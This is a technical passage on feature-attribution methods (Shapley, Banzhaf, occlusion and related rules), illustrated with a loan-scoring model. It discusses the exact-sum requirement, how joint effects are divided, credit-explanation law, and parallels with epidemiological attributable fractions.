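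An auditor who can run the model has better tests. For example, they can invent an application that differs from the baseline only in income and compute its attributions. Income should get 10 points and the other features zero. If the code swaps income and history, history will get the 10 points, which reveals the mistake even though the total is still correct. The same test works for Banzhaf values and occlusion.

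The auditor could also recalculate the Shapley values from scratch. With four features this takes at most 16 runs of the model, one for each set of features, but with 20 features it can take more than a million. An occlusion attribution is easier to verify because it takes only two runs, one with the feature and one without it. However, occlusion attributions need not sum to the prediction, so the auditor can't use their total as a check.

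### Matching an explanation to the recorded decision

An exact sum is more useful for reconciliation. Suppose the lender's file contains the applicant's score of 648, the baseline of 600 and the four Shapley values. Anyone can check that the baseline and the values add up to the score without access to the model. If the lender had retrained the model since the decision, and the new version gave the same applicant 655, an explanation from the new version would sum to 655 instead of 648, and the auditor would notice the mismatch.

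This works only if the recorded output and the explanation are on the same scale. For many classifiers, SHAP's default attributions are in log-odds, while the lender's file may contain a probability. In the earlier two-feature example, an auditor who compared the total log-odds of 0 with the probability of 0.5 would see a false mismatch. As SHAP's developers explain, users need to convert the total to a probability before comparing it with the model's predicted probability. They also need to keep the applicants in the same order in both sets of results.

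Agreement with the record is still limited evidence. The swapped attributions reconcile with a score of 648 just as well as the correct ones.

Other methods can support reconciliation too. A lender that uses occlusion could save the output the software calculated for the full application alongside the attributions, and an auditor could compare that output with the score on file. This comparison would also reveal a change of model. The advantage of efficiency is that the attributions' total has to agree with the output, so the lender cannot alter just one attribution without creating a mismatch.

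### What the law requires of credit explanations

Lenders might still need exact sums if the law demanded them. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give its reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. The reasons must be "specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action". The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

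Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives for a decision based on a credit score must accurately describe factors it actually scored, and the lender cannot leave out a principal reason. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The commentary sets no required number of reasons and says that more than four are unlikely to help. None of this requires the lender to state points for each factor, let alone points that sum to the gap.

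The commentary also leaves the choice of method open. It accepts finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for people who just passed or for all applicants. Both methods suit a traditional scorecard, where each factor has its own points and the differences from the average add up automatically. The loan model's joint term has no separate points for income, history and collateral, so the lender would first have to decide how to treat the 12 points they produce together.

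The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which issues Regulation B, applied these rules to complex algorithms in two circulars. In 2022 it said lenders must give specific reasons even when their models are hard to interpret. It added that explanations produced after the fact only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of those explanations. In 2023 it said lenders cannot pick the closest reason from a sample form if that reason is not accurate.

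In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, but this did not repeal Regulation B or its official commentary. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons doesn't depend on whether either circular is still in effect, because the circulars only interpreted existing duties. Anyone citing one as current guidance should first check the CFPB's list of withdrawals.

European law puts more emphasis on making the decision understandable. The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the EU Court of Justice decided in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the General Data Protection Regulation entitled the customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex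 formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that telling people how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be enough.

This suggestion fits some attributions better than others. Suppose a second applicant has the same credit history and account age as the first, but income and collateral at their baseline values. The second applicant scores 626, and the lender requires 630. That is 22 points below the first applicant's 648, and the Shapley values for the difference are −16 for income and −6 for collateral. These values sum exactly to the difference and suggest that both features matter, but they don't show that the second applicant would score 636 and pass with the first applicant's income alone, or that the first applicant's collateral alone would leave the score at 626.

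For Regulation B, the Shapley values could help the lender identify income as the main reason. Doubling both values would make the sum wrong but leave their ranking unchanged. These legal texts require accurate reasons or an intelligible account, which a lender can give without an exact sum.

The Court also ruled that a company that refuses to disclose information because it is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests. An authority with that information might be able to run much stronger tests than adding up the attributions.

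### Finding out what the model relies on

Attributions can sum exactly to the output gap and still be unstable or mislead people about what a model relies on. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examines how much Shapley values can change if a few more cases with unknown outcomes are added to a decision tree's training data. For example, if 10 of the 30 cases that reach one end point of the tree belong to the target class, the tree predicts a probability of 0.333 there. One more case would change this to 0.323 or 0.355, depending on its class. The Shapley values for each version of the tree sum exactly to that version's gap, so an auditor can't tell from the sum how much they vary. Zhu and colleagues propose reporting a range for each attribution, and the same approach works for Banzhaf values.

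Sarpong and Commey's checklist for researchers shows how much else an auditor might need to know. They offer it as a proposal, not an agreed standard. Its ten items ask authors to report:

1. the model, its training and the output they are explaining
2. what counts as a feature, and any changes made for display
3. the baseline or reference inputs
4. how the method represents missing features
5. the path, sets of features or sampling scheme
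6. which axioms the method satisfies and which it doesn't
7. approximation error, random seeds and uncertainty
8. the result of a sanity check
9. measures of faithfulness and stability
10. known ways the method can fail in this setting

Item 6 includes efficiency as one of several axioms. The sanity check in item 8 tests whether attributions change when researchers replace the model's learned weights with random ones or train the model on shuffled labels. If the attributions barely change, they are not a good guide to what the model learned. Sarpong and Commey consider this check necessary but not sufficient.

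Their sample report describes Shapley values for a tree-based credit-risk model with 14 features and 1,000 reference applicants. The calculation is exact, so there is no sampling error to report. But they still include a sanity check and a measure of faithfulness, and they warn that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, which can distort the attributions.

The faithfulness measure in that report is infidelity. Researchers change the input, use the attributions to predict how the output will change, and average the squared errors of those predictions. An exact sum guarantees a correct prediction when every feature returns to its baseline value, but not when only some do. If the lender removes only collateral from the first applicant's application, the Shapley value predicts a fall of 4 points when the actual fall is 12, a squared error of 64. Occlusion predicts this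 fall exactly. If the lender removes all four features, the Shapley values correctly predict a fall of 48 points, while occlusion predicts 72, a squared error of 576. Which method has the lower infidelity therefore depends on which changes the auditor tests.

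## How an exact sum forces joint effects to be divided

Removing collateral either lowers the applicant's score by 12 points or leaves it unchanged, but collateral's Shapley value is 4 because efficiency requires the attributions of separate features to account for all 12 joint points. This is the main objection to requiring an exact sum. *Feature Importance* (2023) makes a related complaint about Shapley values in general, that a value such as 7.2 has no clear meaning on its own and users simply read larger values as more important.

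### Why the shares must add up to one

The objection rests on a short derivation. Write $d(T)$ for the interaction term of a set of features $T$, the part of the output gap that appears only when all of $T$ is present. To find it, take $v(T)$ and subtract the terms of all the smaller sets inside $T$:

$$d(T) = v(T) - \sum_{R \subsetneq T} d(R)$$

For income, history and collateral, this gives 42 − 10 − 20 = 12. The terms for all the sets sum to the output gap, $v(N)$.

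Now take a simple game that is worth 1 when all of $T$ is present and 0 otherwise. Call the attribution that feature $i$ receives in this game its share, $\lambda_i(T)$. The null-player axiom gives features outside $T$ a share of zero. By linearity, a feature's attribution in the full game adds up its shares of all the terms it belongs to:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \lambda_i(T)\, d(T)$$

Adding these attributions over all features gives

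$$\sum_i \phi_i = \sum_T d(T) \sum_{i \in T} \lambda_i(T).$$

If the shares of every term add up to one, the right-hand side is $v(N)$. Il Idrissi and colleagues use this argument to show that their rules for sharing out interaction terms are efficient. The converse also holds, because an efficient rule must also give an exact sum in the simple game, where the gap is 1 and the attributions are the shares themselves, so the shares must add up to one. The converse relies on the sum being exact in every game, since in one particular game a surplus on one term could cancel a shortfall on another.

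All 12 joint points must therefore be divided among income, history and collateral. Efficiency alone would allow a split of 12, 0 and 0, or even 20, −4 and −4. Only the symmetry axiom requires 4 points each.

Liu and colleagues note that every average of marginal contributions satisfies linearity and the null-player axiom, so Banzhaf values and occlusion also give each feature a share of a joint effect. Collateral's share is the total weight that a method gives to sets that already contain income and history.

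| Method | Share for each of the three features | Points each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 1/3 | 4 | 12 |
| Banzhaf values | 1/4 | 3 | 9 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 12 | 36 |
| Adding each feature alone to the baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the Shapley shares add up to one.

### Whether equal shares are arbitrary

No fact about the loan model says that a third of the joint effect belongs to collateral. To see how much the equal split hides, suppose a second lender adopts SHAP's small explanatory model, 600 + 14I + 24H + 6A + 4C, as its actual scoring rule. The applicant's score and Shapley values stay the same, but the two lenders' models respond differently to changes in the application:

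| Change | Original model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Remove collateral from the full application | −12 | −4 |
| Remove income from the full application | −22 | −14 |
| Remove income and history from the full application | −42 | −38 |
| Add collateral to the baseline | 0 | +4 |
| Remove all four features | −48 | −48 |

If both lenders require 640 points, an applicant who withdraws the collateral scores 636 with the first lender and fails, but scores 644 with the second and passes. The Shapley values do not show this difference.

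Any method that reports one number per feature will give some different models the same attributions. With four features, the removal game has 15 values besides the zero for the empty set, and four attributions are not enough to recover them all. For example, a model that scores 600 + 22I + 32H + 6A + 12C has the same occlusion attributions as the original loan model, even though it gives the applicant 672 points. Methods differ in which information they preserve. Shapley values determine the total output gap, while occlusion attributions determine how much the output changes when any single feature is removed.

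*Shapley values for feature selection* (Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, 2021) describes a principle that also supports equal shares, called balanced contributions. It requires any two features to gain equally from each other's presence. Removing collateral from the game would lower income's Shapley value from 14 to 10, and removing income would lower collateral's from 4 to 0, so each would lose 4. If collateral received all 12 joint points, it would gain 12 from income's presence, while income would gain nothing from collateral's. The Shapley value is the only attribution that satisfies both balanced contributions and efficiency.

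This principle supports equality more than it supports the exact sum. Banzhaf values and occlusion also satisfy it, since income and collateral each gain 3 from the other under Banzhaf values and 12 under occlusion. The principle also concerns fairness between cooperating players, and features have no claim to fair treatment.

Fryer and colleagues warn that a fair division can be a poor guide to action. In their example, a game has three features. The first is worth nothing alone but raises the value of any group it joins to 10, the maximum. Each of the other two is worth 7 alone, and together they are still worth 7. The Shapley values are 2, 4 and 4. An analyst who kept the two features with the highest values would get 7, although the first feature and either of the others would give 10.

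Calling the split "arbitrary" is fair if it means that the model does not determine the split, but too strong if it means that there is no reason to prefer one split to another. Giving up efficiency does not end the splitting either. The model does not determine collateral's Banzhaf share of 3 points any more than it determines its Shapley share of 4.

### Predictions that are entirely joint effects

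*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) examines an extreme case, a model that multiplies together independent features that each average zero. If any feature is missing, the expected output is zero, so the whole prediction is a single interaction term. Shapley values divide the prediction equally among the $d$ features, whatever their values. For inputs of 10, 2 and 0.5, the prediction is 10 and each feature gets 3.33.

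Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are uninformative for such models. They mainly blame the linearity axiom, which they call additivity, because the sum of two games often has no clear meaning for a single model. To show what the axiom does, they consider a rule that gives nothing to features with no effect and divides the output gap equally among the rest. In the loan example, this rule would give each of the four features 12 points. It satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom, but it is useless for telling features apart. They argue that Shapley values are no more informative for the product model than this rule is for a linear one.

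The product example does not depend on linearity, though. All its features have the same marginal contributions, so symmetry makes their attributions equal and efficiency then determines the amount. Occlusion and Banzhaf values would also be equal across the features, at 10 and 2.5 points each, respectively. The information about input sizes is lost earlier, when the analyst replaces a missing feature with its average, because replacing either 10 or 0.5 with zero reduces the product to zero. The example therefore counts more against using the removal game to measure importance than against requiring an exact sum.

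The number of features sharing a joint effect also matters. Suppose a gap of 12 points appears only when income and collateral are both known, so each gets 6. Then the lender adds a second copy of the collateral field. If the removal game uses matching data, either copy reveals the other. By the formulas in Kumar and colleagues' paper, income's attribution rises to 8 and each copy gets 2, even though the model's predictions for real applicants stay the same. They point out that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could give different results because one included a feature that duplicates a sensitive one.

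They trace this problem partly to the requirement that attributions add up to the prediction. But adding a duplicate feature changes the attribution problem for all three methods, including the two without that requirement. Banzhaf values would change from 6 and 6 to 9, 3 and 3, and occlusion values from 12 and 12 to 12, 0 and 0.

Kumar and colleagues also doubt that people want a joint effect divided at all. They borrow an example from Peter Lipton, a philosopher of explanation, about beetles that grow longer wings at certain temperatures if they have either of two mutations. Lipton argued that people prefer to explain the long wings by the temperature, because it is necessary and neither mutation is. For a beetle with both mutations, Shapley values give temperature two thirds of the credit and each mutation a sixth. That ranking agrees with Lipton, but a reader cannot tell from the numbers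 that the temperature was necessary.

### When the order decides who gets the joint effect

Gosiewska and Biecek (2019), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, show what the division can conceal in a trained model. Their random forest predicts whether passengers survived the sinking of the Titanic. It gives a two-year-old boy in second class a 96.4% chance, which is 55.6 percentage points above the average. They explain the prediction with Break Down, a method that adds the features in one chosen order:

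| Order | Sex | Class | Age | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, class, age | −19.0 | −6.6 | +81.2 | 55.6 |
| Sex, age, class | −19.0 | +48.0 | +26.6 | 55.6 |

Travelling second class lowers the prediction in one explanation and raises it in the other, though both sums are exact. Once the boy's sex is known, class and age have a joint effect of 54.6 points, all of which goes to whichever is added last. SHAP attributes 41 points to age, 24 to class and −9 to sex. A reader who sees only the 24 points for class cannot tell that the effect of second class changes sign with the passenger's age.

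In Gosiewska and Biecek's comparison, relaxing the exact-sum requirement did not give a clearer answer. LIME's attributions, which need not add up to the prediction, have the opposite sign to SHAP's for all three features.

One of two proposed remedies is to sample many orders and report how much each feature's contribution varies. For the loan applicant, account age's contribution would not vary, while collateral's would range from 0 to 12. This range shows that collateral's average of 4 comes from a joint effect.

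The other remedy, a method called iBreakDown, first measures the effect of each feature alone and the extra effect of each pair. It then adds features to the explanation in order of effect size, treating a strongly interacting pair as one item. For the boy on the Titanic, it reports a single contribution of 53.5 points for age and class together. The contributions still sum to the gap, so an explanation can be exact without splitting every joint effect. Interaction indices, such as the one in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019), develop this idea by giving sets of features their own attributions.

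Gosiewska and Biecek ran iBreakDown on 28 data sets to find out how common such interactions are. They trained four models on each data set and explained 50 predictions per model, for a total of 5,600 explanations. They state that about 71% of the explanations contained interactions, but the counts in their tables come to about 36%. By those counts, random forests were the only type of model with interactions in a majority of explanations (51%).

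The method also found interactions in 15% of explanations for depth-one boosted trees, which should be additive. The paper suggests correlated features as the reason, but its algorithm averages over the data without matching, which cannot create interactions in an additive output. Converting log-odds to probabilities could, so the choice of scale may explain these cases better. Even with the lower figure, interactions are common enough that how joint effects are divided matters in practice. However, the benchmark does not measure whether splitting them misleads anyone.

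### When features duplicate each other's effect

The 12 joint points in the loan example are a bonus for having three features together. Joint effects can also be negative. Suppose a lender adds 12 points if an applicant has collateral, a guarantor, or both. Each feature is worth 12 points alone, so the interaction term has to be −12 to bring the total for both back to 12. Shapley values give each feature 6 points.

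Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, argue that efficiency undervalues features in such cases. They define the interaction between two features, given a set $T$ of others, as the change in one feature's marginal contribution when the other is already present:

$$I_{ij}(T) = v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T)$$

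Under the first theorem, a feature's Shapley value equals its effect when added alone to the baseline plus a weighted sum of its interactions. For collateral in the original loan model, the first part is 0 and the second is 4. Under the second theorem, all interactions are nonnegative exactly when the game is convex, meaning a player's marginal contribution never shrinks as the group it joins grows.

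In a convex game, the Shapley value gives every group of players at least what it could earn on its own, so no group has a reason to leave. Chang and colleagues regard this as an implicit assumption behind efficiency, in which players divide the full total because cooperating is their best option. The assumption fails for collateral and a guarantor, since each gets 6 but could earn 12 alone. The theorems are sound, but features do not choose whether to cooperate, so this was always a weak reason to require an exact sum for models. The more important claim is that the resulting attributions are misleading.

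They support it with a function of eight features, each either present or absent:

$$\max(x_1, x_2, x_3, 4x_4) + \max(6x_5, 6x_6, 6x_7, 7x_8)$$

Feature 8 can contribute 7 and feature 4 only 4, yet their Shapley values are 2.5 and 3.25. Feature 8 loses credit because three other features can nearly replace it. Efficiency alone cannot explain this reversal, because Banzhaf values, which need not sum to the prediction, make it larger, at 1.75 for feature 8 and 3.125 for feature 4. Both methods average over groups in which other features already provide most of what feature 8 would add.

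The paper's remedy, Aggregated Positive Interactions (API), uses the same formula as the first theorem but replaces every negative interaction with zero. It gives feature 8 the full 7 and feature 4 the full 4. The attributions across all eight features total 32, although the output gap is 11. In convex games, API equals the Shapley value, so it leaves the 4-4-4 split in the original loan model unchanged, and the objection to dividing positive joint effects still applies.

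Chang and colleagues tested API on two image classifiers and a language model that judges film reviews. In one test, they divided images into 400 patches and added them in order of attribution until the classifier's output nearly matched its output for the full image. This took 203 patches on average with API, compared with 272 with Kernel SHAP, 282 with Shapley values estimated by the team's own sampling method and 343 with Integrated Gradients. In a negative film review, the estimated Shapley values highlighted only "hardly be", while API highlighted the whole phrase "can hardly be taken seriously on any level". But the team gives few text examples and acknowledges that Kernel SHAP sometimes scored better on tests of inserting and deleting patches.

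The results suggest that ignoring negative interactions can help find a small set of features sufficient to reproduce a prediction. They do not isolate the effect of dropping efficiency, because API also violates linearity. The tests used only the ranking of the patches, so the sum did not directly affect the results.

API would also be a risky choice for a credit score. If the original lender reported risk as the negative of the score, the joint term would become −12 and collateral's attribution would go from 4 to 0. Its Shapley value would only change sign, from 4 to −4. Chang and colleagues themselves advise caution when decreases in the output are meaningful, as in regression problems.

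### Causes that add up to more than 100%

Epidemiologists have long asked how to credit several causes for one outcome. *Educational note*, a guide to types of causes, describes an influential model that Kenneth Rothman proposed in 1976. In this model, a sufficient cause is a set of conditions that together produce a disease, and each condition in the set is a component cause. If any component is missing, that set does not produce the disease.

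Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, give hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 person-years:

| | Non-drinkers | Drinkers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 1 | 3 |
| Smokers | 4 | 12 |

Among people who both smoke and drink, removing smoking would lower the rate from 12 to 3, so 75% of cases are attributable to smoking. Removing alcohol would lower it from 12 to 4, so 67% are attributable to alcohol. The two fractions sum to 142% because removing either exposure would prevent some of the same cases. Occlusion does the same calculation for a model. It gives smoking 9 and alcohol 8, a total of 17, while the gap between 12 and the background rate of 1 is only 11. The total is 6 too high because it counts the joint effect of 6 twice. Shapley values would split the joint effect equally, giving smoking 6 and alcohol 5, which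 sum to 11.

Rothman and Greenland say the sum of such fractions has no upper limit, and describe a dispute in which critics overlooked this. In the 1970s, US government scientists proposed that occupational exposures caused as much as 40% of cancer. Critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes and replied that much less than 40% was left. The reply was fallacious because one case of cancer can have several causes.

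*On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023) gives a similar example for lung cancer. Of 35 cases among people exposed to both smoking and asbestos, 21 needed both exposures. Removing smoking would prevent 30 cases, or 86%, and removing asbestos would prevent 25, or 71% (the manuscript prints 61%, an arithmetic slip).

Some epidemiologists reject dividing joint effects altogether. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) calls it "often arbitrary" to attribute an outcome to one cause instead of another, and cites the statistician Oscar Kempthorne's view that dividing causation among interacting factors is meaningless. Rothman and Greenland use the example of yellow shanks, a trait that appears in certain strains of fowl only when they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds every strain yellow corn will think the trait is genetic, while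 one who feeds a single susceptible strain different diets will attribute it to the corn. Rothman and Greenland see no reasonable way to allocate the trait between genes and diet.

Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* reports an unsettled debate over whether attributable fractions may add to more than 100%. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* proposes weights that sum to exactly 100%, but it assigns them to classes of sufficient causes, so a combination of exposures can have its own weight.

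Removing any one of income, history and collateral loses the same 12 points, just as removing either smoking or asbestos prevents the same 21 cases, so occlusion's total of 72 for a gap of 48 is no more a mistake than attributable fractions that sum to 142%. *Unraveling Causality* separates the question "what if?" from "why does it happen?", and attributable fractions answer the first. The precedent does not show that a lender who wants to account for 48 points is wrong to divide them, because score points can sensibly be split, whereas a case of cancer either occurs or does not.

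Epidemiologists also face some difficulties that don't arise with models. Levine objects that an attributable fraction means little unless someone can name an intervention that would remove the risk and change nothing else. Replacing a model's input with its baseline value is such an intervention, although an applicant may be unable to make the same change in real life.

An analyst can also run one applicant through every combination of features, while epidemiologists usually see only averages over different people. Pearce and Greenland show that those averages can hide interactions. Suppose one person falls ill if exposed to either of two hazards, and another only if exposed to both. Each hazard alone makes half the group ill and the two together make everyone ill, so the effects appear to add up. The same problem can arise with models when the removal game averages over many reference inputs,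 because positive interactions for some inputs can cancel negative ones for others.

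## Banzhaf values, and rescaling them to restore the sum

Banzhaf values give the loan applicant's income 13 points, history 23, collateral 3 and account age 6. The total is 45, three points short of the output gap of 48, because Banzhaf values assign only 9 of the 12 joint points. Rescaling the four numbers would restore the exact sum, but it would also change account age's 6, the only attribution that is the same under every method.

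### Equal weight for every set of features

A feature's Banzhaf value is its marginal contribution averaged over all sets of the other features, with the same weight on each set. With $n$ features there are $2^{n-1}$ such sets, so

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Collateral can join eight sets of other features. It adds 12 points to {I, H} and to {I, H, A} and nothing to the other six, so its Banzhaf value is 24/8 = 3. Income adds 10 points to every set, plus 12 more to the two sets that contain both history and collateral, so its value is 10 + 3 = 13. By the same calculation, history's value is 23. Account age always adds 6 points, so its value is 6.

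The Shapley value averages the same marginal contributions with different weights:

| Other features already present | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sets | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Total weight, Shapley | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Total weight, Banzhaf | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 |

With many features, almost all the Banzhaf weight falls on sets that contain about half of them.

The Banzhaf value comes from the study of voting, where Lionel Penrose (1946) and John Banzhaf (1965) used it to measure power. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) explains it as the probability that a voter has the swing vote, which turns a losing coalition into a winning one. These probabilities need not sum to one. In a three-member committee that decides by majority, each member is decisive when the other two disagree, which happens half the time, so the three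 values sum to 1.5. The sum exceeds one because both members of the majority are decisive in a 2–1 vote.

Karczmarz, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models*, note that efficiency, the requirement that values sum exactly to the total, is considered essential in research on cost-sharing but not in research on voting power. They prefer Banzhaf values for explaining models, partly because each one is the expected change in the prediction when a feature joins a random set of others. They argue that Shapley values achieve the exact sum by depending on the order of features, which they find unintuitive, and ask why the description (man, 40) should differ from (40, man).

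The Shapley value averages over both orders and treats the two descriptions alike, so this objection is weaker than it sounds. The Shapley value is also an expected change, and it differs from the Banzhaf value only in how the set of features is drawn.

An average of marginal contributions gives an exact sum in every game only if its weights come from a random order of the features, according to a 1988 theorem of Weber cited in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*. Banzhaf values weight all sets equally. With three or more features, no random order produces those weights, so Banzhaf values do not give an exact sum in every game.

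### Where the missing three points went

Picking a set of other features with equal probability amounts to tossing a coin for each one. Collateral collects the 12 joint points only if the coins put both income and history in the set, which has a probability of 1/4. In general, as *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) shows, each member of a $k$-feature interaction term gets $1/2^{k-1}$ of it. The term therefore enters the sum $k$ times with that weight:

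$$\sum_i \beta_i = \sum_{T \neq \emptyset} \frac{|T|}{2^{|T|-1}}\, d(T)$$

| Features in the interaction term | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share for each feature, Shapley | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/10 |
| Share for each feature, Banzhaf | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/512 |
| Weight in the Banzhaf sum | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 5/16 | 5/256 |

For the loan applicant, the separate effects contribute 36 points and the joint term contributes three quarters of 12, so the Banzhaf sum is 36 + 9 = 45. If a model has no interactions among three or more features, Banzhaf and Shapley values are identical and both sums are exact. The Banzhaf sum includes only about 2% of a joint effect that needs ten features. A negative joint term can make the sum too large. If the loan's joint term were −12 instead of 12, the gap would be 24 and the Banzhaf sum would be 27.

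Using a probability other than 0.5 for including each feature does not generally restore the sum, because terms of different sizes need different probabilities. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, study the generalisation in which each feature is present independently with its own probability. If that probability is $p$ for every feature, each member of a $k$-feature term gets $p^{k-1}$ of it, so the term has a weight of $kp^{k-1}$ in the sum. An exact sum needs a weight of 1, which requires $p$ to be 0.5 for a pair and about 0.577 for a triple.

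Averaging the results over all values of $p$ from 0 to 1 does restore the sum, because the average of $p^{k-1}$ is $1/k$, the Shapley share. This also connects Banzhaf values with Integrated Gradients. Collateral's slope of 12α² averages 4 over the line from the baseline to the applicant, which is its Integrated Gradients attribution, and the slope at the midpoint is 3, which is its Banzhaf value.

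### The best straight-line fit

Banzhaf values can also be used to approximate a model, which is a separate problem from sharing out its prediction. Suppose the lender wants to replace the loan model with a simple points table that has a starting score and a fixed number of points per feature. In the table that comes closest to the model over all 16 combinations of features, each feature's points equal its Banzhaf value.

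Hammer and Holzman (1992), in *Approximations of Pseudo-Boolean Functions; Applications to Game Theory*, solved this problem for any function of present-or-absent variables. They chose $a_0$ and the slopes $a_i$ to minimise the total squared error

$$\sum_{S \subseteq N}\Big[v(S) - a_0 - \sum_{i \in S} a_i\Big]^2.$$

The best slopes are the average marginal contributions, which are the Banzhaf values. For the joint term 12IHC, their formula gives −3 + 3I + 3H + 3C, so the best table for the whole loan model is

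$$597 + 13I + 23H + 6A + 3C.$$

This table gives the right average score over the 16 combinations, 619.5. But it gives 597 at the baseline, where the model gives 600, and 642 for the full application, where the model gives 648. The fit gives those two combinations the same weight as the others, so it doesn't have to match either exactly.

Hammer and Holzman prove that the fit gives a slope of zero to a feature with no effect and equal slopes to interchangeable features. If one feature adds at least as much as another to every set that contains neither, its slope is at least as large.

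They also find the best fit that matches the function exactly when no features are present and when all of them are. One application they had in mind was replacing inconsistent degrees of belief with proper probabilities, which must still be 0 for an impossible event and 1 for a certain one. The new slopes are the Banzhaf values plus the same constant for every feature, which is 0.75 for the loan model.

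It is tempting to conclude that an exact sum makes for a bad fit. The loan example suggests otherwise:

| Starting score | Slopes | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 597 | Banzhaf values | 9 |
| 600 | Banzhaf values | 18 |
| 600 | Banzhaf values plus 0.75 each | 29.8 |
| 600 | Shapley values | 30 |
| 595.5 | Shapley values | 9.75 |

Shapley values fit almost as well as Banzhaf values when each is given its best starting score. Most of the extra error comes from requiring the table to start at the baseline score of 600 while its slopes sum to 48.

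The best fit also depends on how errors are weighted. Counting all 16 combinations equally suits a lender who wants to predict the effect of arbitrary changes. Marichal and Mathonet describe an earlier result by Charnes and colleagues, in which the Shapley value is also a best fit when the sets are weighted unequally and the sum must be exact. The Kernel SHAP estimator uses that result. In *Kernel Banzhaf*, Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024) built a similar estimator for Banzhaf values by coding each feature as +1/2 when present and −1/2 when absent, which removes the need for a starting score. The paper describes Hammer and Holzman's result as limited to games whose values are 0 or 1 and never fall when a player joins, but their 1992 theorem covers any real-valued game.

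### What replaces efficiency

*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* credits Grabisch and Roubens with showing in 1999 that the Banzhaf value, which lacks efficiency, is the only semivalue with a property called 2-efficiency. Under this property, if two features are merged into one that is either wholly present or wholly absent, the merged feature's attribution must equal the sum of the two original attributions.

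Suppose the lender merges income and history into a single "financial record", R. The score becomes 600 + 30R + 6A + 12RC, and the joint term now involves only two features:

| | Income and history, added | Merged record | Collateral before | Collateral after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | 13 + 23 = 36 | 36 | 3 | 6 |
| Shapley | 14 + 24 = 38 | 36 | 4 | 6 |

Merging two members of a $k$-feature term leaves $k-1$ members, so the merged feature's Banzhaf share is $1/2^{k-2}$, twice the $1/2^{k-1}$ that each original feature had. Under the Shapley rule, the merged feature gets $1/(k-1)$, while the two originals together had $2/k$. These are equal only when $k$ is 2.

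Practitioners often merge features. A lender might report latitude and longitude as "location", or combine several columns that encode one category. Under 2-efficiency, the attribution of a feature made by merging two others equals the sum of their separate attributions.

The guarantee does not cover the other features. Collateral's Banzhaf value doubles from 3 to 6, and the sum of all the attributions rises from 45 to 48. The guarantee also does not extend to merging three features. The Banzhaf values of income, history and collateral sum to 39, but if the lender merges all three, the merged feature gets 42. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) advises against comparing attributions from different groupings, because each grouping defines a different game.

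The same property partly explains what happens when a lender duplicates a field. In the earlier example with two copies of the collateral field, the copies' Banzhaf values add up to collateral's original 6 points, while their Shapley values total only 4. This helps an auditor who worries that duplicating a sensitive feature could hide its influence, but the advantage is limited, because with three copies each gets a Banzhaf value of 1.5 and the total falls to 4.5.

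### Two ways to restore the sum

An analyst who likes Banzhaf values but needs the total to be 48 can multiply every attribution by 48/45, or add a quarter of the missing three points to each:

| Rule | Income | History | Collateral | Account age | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | 13 | 23 | 3 | 6 | 45 |
| Common factor, 48/45 | 13.87 | 24.53 | 3.20 | 6.40 | 48 |
| Equal addition, 0.75 | 13.75 | 23.75 | 3.75 | 6.75 | 48 |
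| Shapley | 14 | 24 | 4 | 6 | 48 |

Account age adds exactly 6 points to any set of features, yet the two methods give it 6.40 or 6.75. The three missing points came from the joint effect of income, history and collateral. Account age has no role in that effect, but both methods give it part of those points. If the lender also records the applicant's favourite colour, which the model ignores, the equal addition becomes 3/5 = 0.6 points per feature, so the colour gets 0.6 points instead of 0.

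Shapley's theorem makes some such defect inevitable, because any rule other than his that guarantees an exact sum must break symmetry, linearity or the null-player axiom:

- The common factor turns zeros into zeros and equal values into equal values. It therefore keeps the null-player and symmetry axioms and must break linearity.
- The equal addition depends linearly on the game and treats all features alike. It keeps linearity and symmetry, so it must break the null-player axiom.

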